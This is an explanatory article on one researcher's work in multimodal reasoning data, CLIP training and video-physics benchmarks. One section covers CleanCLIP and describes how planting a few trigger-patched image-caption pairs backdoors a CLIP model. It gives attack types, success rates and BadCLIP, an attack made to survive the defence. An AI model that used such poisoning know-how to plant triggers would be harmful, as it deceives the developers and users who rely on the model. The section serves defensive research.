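The improvement over the untrained PLMs is large at every size, but the lead over the best competing model shrinks from 7.9 points to 1.3. At 8 billion parameters, InternVL-3 was six points ahead on MATH500, a text-only maths test, and Qwen2.5-VL was 3.3 points ahead on MMMU-Pro. MMMU-Pro includes questions on art and the humanities, and a dataset built around maths probably prepares a model poorly for those. Accuracy was still rising at 2.5 million examples, so more data of the same kind might have widened the lead.

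The descriptions also reduced the number of tokens needed for self-consistency. A HoneyBee-trained model normally describes the image again for every solution it samples, but it can write the description once and reuse it. For 64 solutions on MathVista, this cut the output from 42,600 tokens to 24,500 with similar accuracy. The paper reports a 73% reduction, but its token counts give 42%. The 73% is close to how many more tokens the ordinary method uses than the one that reuses the description (74%).

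### OpenThoughts and the choice of teacher

Bansal has also worked on much larger data projects led by other people. He co-authored Dynosaur (2023), which used a language model to turn descriptions of existing datasets into instructions and answers for supervised fine-tuning. He was the seventh author of DataComp-LM (2024), which gave researchers a shared pool of web text and fixed training recipes so they could compare ways of selecting pretraining data.

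*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to reasoning, with more than 1,000 controlled experiments that changed one step of the data pipeline at a time. In most experiments, the researchers built a dataset of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and averaged its scores on eight tests. The final dataset has 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in maths, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53% on the AIME 2025 maths competition, 51% on recent LiveCodeBench programming problems and 54% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Over 12 tests, it averaged 12.4 points more than DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 2.1 more than the next-best model with open training data.

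In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) did the same for agents. The choice of tasks mattered most. Scores on a subset of SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, ranged from 0% to about 32% depending on which of 95 task sources was used. The final dataset has 100,000 records of an agent at work. Qwen3-32B trained on it averaged 44.8% over seven tests, compared with 40.9% for Nemotron-Terminal-32B, the best earlier model with open data. The trained Qwen model scored 54.0% on SWE-Bench Verified and 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. On MedAgentBench, a medical test, it scored 47.8% and Nemotron scored 62.6%.

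Both projects found that the strongest model wasn't the best teacher. DeepSeek-R1 outscored the smaller QwQ-32B on several tests, including by 23% on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. But students trained on QwQ's solutions to maths problems averaged 44.2%, against 41.6% for those trained on R1's. For code problems, the averages were 44.2% and 42.3%. In the agent experiments, GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of five candidates but by far the worst teacher. Its students averaged 11.9% over three tests, against 18.2% for students of GLM-4.7, an older and weaker open model. GLM-4.7 ranked first only after the team adjusted the scores to give each test equal weight. Before that adjustment, students of Kimi K2.5 had a slightly higher average, 18.6%.

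These results go further than Bansal's at Google DeepMind, where the weaker teacher needed more solutions to win and lost when both wrote the same number. QwQ and GLM-4.7 won with datasets the same size as their rivals', so something about their solutions must have made them easier to learn from. Neither project established what. Codex's solutions may have been harder to learn from partly because OpenAI doesn't release its models' full chains of thought, which would leave a student with less reasoning to imitate.

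The projects agree less on how many sources of questions to use and whether to favor longer examples. HoneyBee did best with a single source and OpenThoughts with one or two per subject, but the agent dataset needed about four, because the best source for fixing software did little for command-line work. Keeping the longer solutions hurt HoneyBee, whereas Raoof and colleagues improved their data by dropping records with fewer than five turns, even when they held total tokens constant. In OpenThoughts, Guha and colleagues deleted the passages in which the teacher reconsidered its work, marked by words such as "wait". The average chain of thought shrank from 11,600 tokens to about 300, and the student's average score fell from 51.4% to 26.3%. HoneyBee's chains of thought average only about 780 tokens and rarely contain such passages, so its longer solutions may simply have been wordier.

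Removing solutions with wrong answers made no clear difference in OpenThoughts, though it had seemed very important for Gemma's solutions. None of the filters beat keeping everything, and the final dataset has no answer check. The teacher models were much stronger than Gemma 2, so they presumably made fewer mistakes, and even a failed attempt at a hard problem may contain useful reasoning. This also makes the earlier result on false positives less surprising, because if students can learn from some solutions with wrong answers, a few faulty steps on the way to a right answer shouldn't do much harm.

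Bansal is sixth of about fifty authors on OpenThoughts, which Guha and colleagues published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. The paper lists him as one of five "additional core contributors" after the five lead authors. It credits him with work on the extended analysis and extra experiments, the writing, and Evalchemy, the software that ran the tests. It doesn't list him among the people who generated the data or did the main training runs. There is no such breakdown for OpenThoughts-Agent, and his place in its author list means little because it comes at the start of an alphabetical run of names.

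All these scores depend on the base model as well as the data, and the base models are ageing. Raoof and colleagues stayed with Qwen3 to keep their experiments comparable, although other groups had moved on to Qwen3.5. They claim the best open-data result only among models of up to 32 billion parameters built on Qwen3 or earlier. HoneyBee's published comparisons include no models newer than Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3. The similarly named *Bee* (2025) introduced a competing open dataset, Honey-Data-15M, which is about six times the size of HoneyBee, and used it to train Bee-8B from Qwen3-8B. HoneyBee's models are built on the older Llama 3.2, so comparing their scores with Bee-8B's wouldn't show which dataset is better.

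## Testing and repairing image and video models

A vision-language model needs an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into a form the language model can use. Many of these encoders are trained contrastively, meaning they learn to match images with their captions. OpenAI's CLIP made this method popular in 2021, and two of Bansal's early papers at UCLA proposed fixes for flaws in it.

### Matching images with captions

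CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a caption. Both embeddings have length 1, so their inner product $\langle I, T \rangle$ measures how similar they are. For a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle I_k,T_j\rangle/\tau}}\right],$$

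where $\tau$ is a learned number that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The first term rewards the model for picking the right caption for each image, and the second for picking the right image for each caption. The trained model can then sort images into categories without any labelled examples. The user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the closest one.

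This loss pulls matching pairs closer together than mismatched ones but doesn't otherwise constrain the layout of the embeddings. In *CyCLIP*, Goel, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that a model could therefore give the same image two different labels. They labelled each test image once by its closest caption and once by the label of its closest training image. The two labels agreed for 45% of images in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and for 16% in ImageNet, which has a thousand. Some of the disagreement probably arose because the model was weak. The team trained it on 3 million pairs, compared with 400 million for the original CLIP, and two error-prone labels will often differ.

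CyCLIP adds two penalties for every two examples $j$ and $k$ in a batch:

$$\left(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle - \langle I_k,T_j\rangle\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\langle I_j,I_k\rangle - \langle T_j,T_k\rangle\right)^2.$$

Suppose one example is a captioned photo of a dog and the other is a captioned photo of a cat. The first penalty pushes the dog photo to be as close to the cat caption as the cat photo is to the dog caption. The second pushes the two photos to be as far apart as the two captions are.

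Agreement between the two labels rose only modestly, to 49% on CIFAR-10 and 19% on ImageNet. In relative terms, accuracy improved by about 10% on both datasets and by 24% on CIFAR-100. On sketches of ImageNet categories, it rose from 10.4% to 12.3%. The advantage nearly disappeared when the team trained a simple classifier on the image embeddings using labelled examples. Average accuracy over 14 datasets was then 58.7% with CyCLIP and 58.0% with CLIP. The penalties apparently improved the fit between images and text much more than they improved the image embeddings. Goel and Bansal were equal first authors.

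### Removing a planted trigger

Developers train models on image-caption pairs from the web, where an attacker can plant bad ones. The attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some images and pairs them with captions naming an unrelated object, such as a banana. A model trained on these pairs learns to connect the pattern with the word, so it labels almost any image containing the trigger as a banana. It behaves normally on other images, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) found that 75 planted pairs among 3 million made the trigger work on 95% of test images.

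Fine-tuning the model on 100,000 clean pairs with the usual contrastive loss, the obvious repair, hardly helped. One trigger still worked 99.8% of the time, presumably because clean data contains no examples of a trigger with a correct caption.

CleanCLIP adds a second loss that handles images and captions separately. It trains the model to place each image near an altered copy of itself and away from other images, and to do the same with captions and their reworded copies. Training minimises a weighted sum of this loss and the usual contrastive one, with equal weights in the main experiments. The false association links a pattern in images to a word in captions, so a loss that never compares images with captions does not reinforce it. To test this, the team measured how far an image's embedding moved when they added the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.62 in the poisoned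 model, 0.57 after CleanCLIP and 0.4 in a model that had never seen the trigger.

Used alone, the second loss cut the success of the simplest attack to 0.9%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images also fell, from 19.1% to 13.1%, as the model began to forget how images relate to text. Using both losses preserved nearly all the accuracy:

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
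|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch (BadNet) | 99.9% | 10.5% | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Faint overlay (Blended) | 99.5% | 9.8% | 18.3% | 18.1% |
| Slight distortion (WaNet) | 99.2% | 0.1% | 18.8% | 18.7% |
| Patch with truthful captions | 83.6% | 11.1% | 19.3% | 19.0% |

The team also poisoned OpenAI's much stronger CLIP model. CleanCLIP cut the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 17%, while accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%. Despite this large improvement, an attacker could still use a trigger that works 17% of the time.

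The defence also depends on having enough clean data of the right kind. With 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the visible patch still worked 53% of the time. When the clean pairs came from a different collection than the original training data, average attack success fell below 10%, but accuracy dropped from 18.9% to about 15%. Bansal and colleagues call this drop minor, though it is about a fifth of the model's accuracy. Fine-tuning the image encoder on 50,000 labelled images removed the triggers almost completely, so it is probably the better choice for a developer who only needs a classifier.

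Sahil Verma and colleagues later found that CleanCLIP largely failed on models pretrained with stronger objectives, including one that already combined the two losses. Siyuan Liang and colleagues designed an attack, BadCLIP, to survive this kind of fine-tuning. CleanCLIP therefore works against the attacks it was built for, but developers can't assume that it makes a model safe.

### Spotting mismatches between captions and videos

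Models that match text with video often fail to detect small changes that make a caption false. For example, "the dog runs away before it eats" and "the dog runs away after it eats" differ by one word, and a single frame isn't enough to tell which is right. In *VideoCon*, Bansal, Bitton and colleagues (2023) built a training set of captions made false by small changes like this.

The team first looked for captions that nobody could confirm from one frame. An image model scored how well each caption matched every frame, and the team kept the captions whose best match scored lowest. PaLM-2, a Google language model, then made each caption false by changing an object, action, attribute, number or spatial relation, reversing the order of events, or adding a plausible detail that wasn't in the video. It also explained each error. A human checker judged 91% of the sampled false captions and 89%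 of the explanations valid.

The team fine-tuned an open video model, mPLUG-Owl-Video, to classify whether a caption fits a video and generate an explanation of any mismatch. They measured classification by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random true caption above a random false one, which is 50% for guessing.

| Training | AUC, PaLM-2's false captions | AUC, people's false captions |
|---|---|---|
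| None | 57.2% | 66.8% |
| Captions from other videos as false examples | 59.7% | 68.9% |
| VideoCon | 84.6% | 78.3% |

The middle row shows that training on obviously wrong captions helped the model very little, so most of the gain came from the near misses. The smaller gain on captions written by people suggests that the model learned some patterns specific to PaLM-2's captions along with the general skill. The model's explanations transferred less well. PaLM-2 judged 65% of them correct for false captions it had written, but only 47% for false captions written by people.

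### Physics in generated videos

By 2024, models could generate convincing videos from a text prompt, and some researchers hoped to use them as simulators for training robots. In *VideoPhy*, Bansal, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether the videos followed everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote candidate prompts about solids and liquids, such as a bottle toppling off a table or rain splashing on a pond. The team checked the prompts by hand, kept 688, and used half of those to test 12 video models.

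Three people watched each video and answered yes or no to whether it matched the prompt and whether it followed physical common sense. For example, the water level should rise when water pours into a glass. The main score is the percentage of videos for which the majority answered yes to both questions. CogVideoX-5B, an open model, came first with 39.6%, and every other model scored below 20%. The two questions need separate answers because a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. Dream Machine, a commercial model, matched the prompt 61.9% of the time but followed physics only 21.8% of the time. All the models did worst on solids hitting solids, where CogVideoX-5B scored 24.4%.

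However, the raters saw the prompt while they judged the physics, which may have influenced them. In *VideoPhy-2*, Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2025) split the questions into separate tasks, so people judging the physics saw only the video. They also replaced yes-or-no answers with ratings from 1 to 5. They preferred ratings to rankings because a rating shows how badly a video fails. A video passed if its average rating on each question, rounded to a whole number, was at least 4.

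The new prompts describe people doing things. Two groups of student authors went through more than 600 actions from existing video datasets and kept those that both groups thought would test physics, which excluded typing and petting a cat. After removing duplicates, they had 197 actions and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write 20 prompts for each. The team tested the models on three prompts per action.

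| Model | All actions | Hard actions |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-14B | 32.6% | 21.9% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosmos-Diffusion-7B | 24.1% | 10.9% |
| Sora | 23.3% | 5.3% |
| Ray2 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| HunyuanVideo-13B | 17.2% | 6.2% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 10.5% | 2.9% |

CogVideoX-5B scored zero on the hard actions because the team defined them as the 60 actions on which it never passed. The other models also did much worse on them, so the actions seem to be hard in general. Sora's result comes from only 60 videos, which the team had to generate by hand, so its place in the middle of the table means little.

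VideoPhy-2 also gives some idea of which physical rules the models get wrong. For each video, Gemini described what happened and proposed three physical rules that should hold. It used the video rather than the prompt because a model may ignore its prompt and show a scene where the prompt's physics doesn't apply. People then marked each rule as followed, broken or impossible to judge. Videos broke about 40% of the rules on conservation of mass or momentum, but less than 20% of those on reflection or buoyancy. In one video from Wan2.1, the best model, a rock rolls uphill and speeds up.

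These scores describe video models up to early 2025 and are a poor guide to current ones. They also exclude Kling and Google's Veo 2, because the team had no API access to them. *PhysResponse* (2026), a study that probes video models with controlled interventions, still cites both tests alongside newer and often narrower benchmarks, such as RigidBench for rigid bodies.

### How well automatic evaluators agree with people

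Human ratings are slow and expensive, so each benchmark came with a model that imitates them. For the first benchmark, Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned their VideoCon model on 12,000 human judgements to make VideoCon-Physics. Its AUC was 82% for judging whether a video matched its prompt and 73% for judging its physics, compared with 73% and 58% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Towards World Simulator* (2024), which introduced a rival benchmark, also reported that general video-language models judged physics poorly when prompted directly. Its evaluator instead checks for key events, then their order, then whether the whole video looks natural.

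The VideoPhy raters agreed with one another 75% of the time on whether a video matched its prompt and 70% of the time on whether it followed physics, which limits how well any evaluator could do.

The second evaluator, VideoPhy-2-AutoEval, had a correlation with human ratings of 0.47 for how well videos follow the prompt and 0.37 for physics, compared with 0.26 and 0.11 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A correlation of 0.37 is still low, since it accounts for only about 14% of the variation in people's physics ratings. AutoEval was 79.1% accurate at predicting whether a video passes both questions, but most videos fail, so an evaluator can be accurate by failing nearly everything. The older VideoCon-Physics reached 75.6% while identifying almost none of the videos that passed. AutoEval found many of them. Its F1 score, which combines how many passing videos an evaluator finds with how often it is right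 when it passes one, was 51.1%, compared with 2.6% for VideoCon-Physics.

As with AI judges of text, averages are more reliable than single judgments. VideoCon-Physics ranked the seven open models in the same order as people did, except that it swapped the third and fourth, but it underrated the commercial model Pika.

### MathVista and OpenVLThinker

Bansal has also worked on several projects that other people led. He contributed to LaViDa, a vision-language model that fills in many words at once instead of writing them one by one. He has also worked on machine learning for climate models and brain scans.

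The most widely used of these projects is *MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a test of 6,141 maths questions that depend on an image, such as a chart, geometry diagram, table or photograph. Most of the questions came from 28 existing datasets, and the team wrote 736 new ones to cover puzzles, graphs of functions and figures from scientific papers. Bansal is the second of ten authors.

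GPT-4V, then the best model, scored 49.9% on MathVista, and people scored 60.3%. The human score comes from Mechanical Turk workers with at least a high school diploma, who had 20 minutes for every five questions, so it isn't an upper limit on human performance. ByteDance's Seed2.1-Pro had reached 90.7% by October 2026, according to the benchmark tracker LLM Reference. On the 1,000-question version that developers usually report, Kimi K2.5 ranked first in June with 90.1%, according to LLM Stats' *MathVista-Mini* page. Stanford AIMS doesn't yet class the test as saturated on its *MathVista MINI* page, but there is little room left to separate the best models.

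In *OpenVLThinker*, Deng, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a vision-language model to reason at length, and tracked its progress on MathVista. Bansal is the second of six authors. They wanted the model to learn from DeepSeek-R1, but R1 can't process images. So one model described each image in words, and a smaller text model trained on R1's output solved the problem from the description. For each problem, the team kept the shortest correct solution out of four, and they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these solutions.

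At first this lowered the model's MathVista score from 68.5% to 48.4%. The solutions were long and repetitive, probably because the descriptions left out details that the teacher kept trying to work out. Cutting each solution off at phrases such as "but wait" raised the score to 62.5%. In OpenThoughts, removing similar passages halved the student's score, but there the teacher could read the whole problem, so reconsidering was more likely to be useful.

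The team then turned to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and learns from the results. A correct answer earns a reward $r$ of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training signal for attempt $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

so if one attempt in four is correct, it gets about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. The model becomes more likely to write solutions like the correct one. The improved model, which can see the images, wrote the solutions for the next round of supervised fine-tuning, and that round started again from the original Qwen model.

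After three rounds, the model scored 70.2% on MathVista, 1.7 points above its starting score. It also gained between one and two points on two other visual maths tests. Most of the work therefore went to undoing the damage from the first round of fine-tuning. The final version of *OpenVLThinker*, published at NeurIPS 2025, argues that a small model still needs this fine-tuning, because with reinforcement learning alone it must search too many possible solutions and rarely learns to check its own work. Newer models of similar size have since overtaken OpenVLThinker's model, including Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking, which LLM Stats lists at 81.4%.
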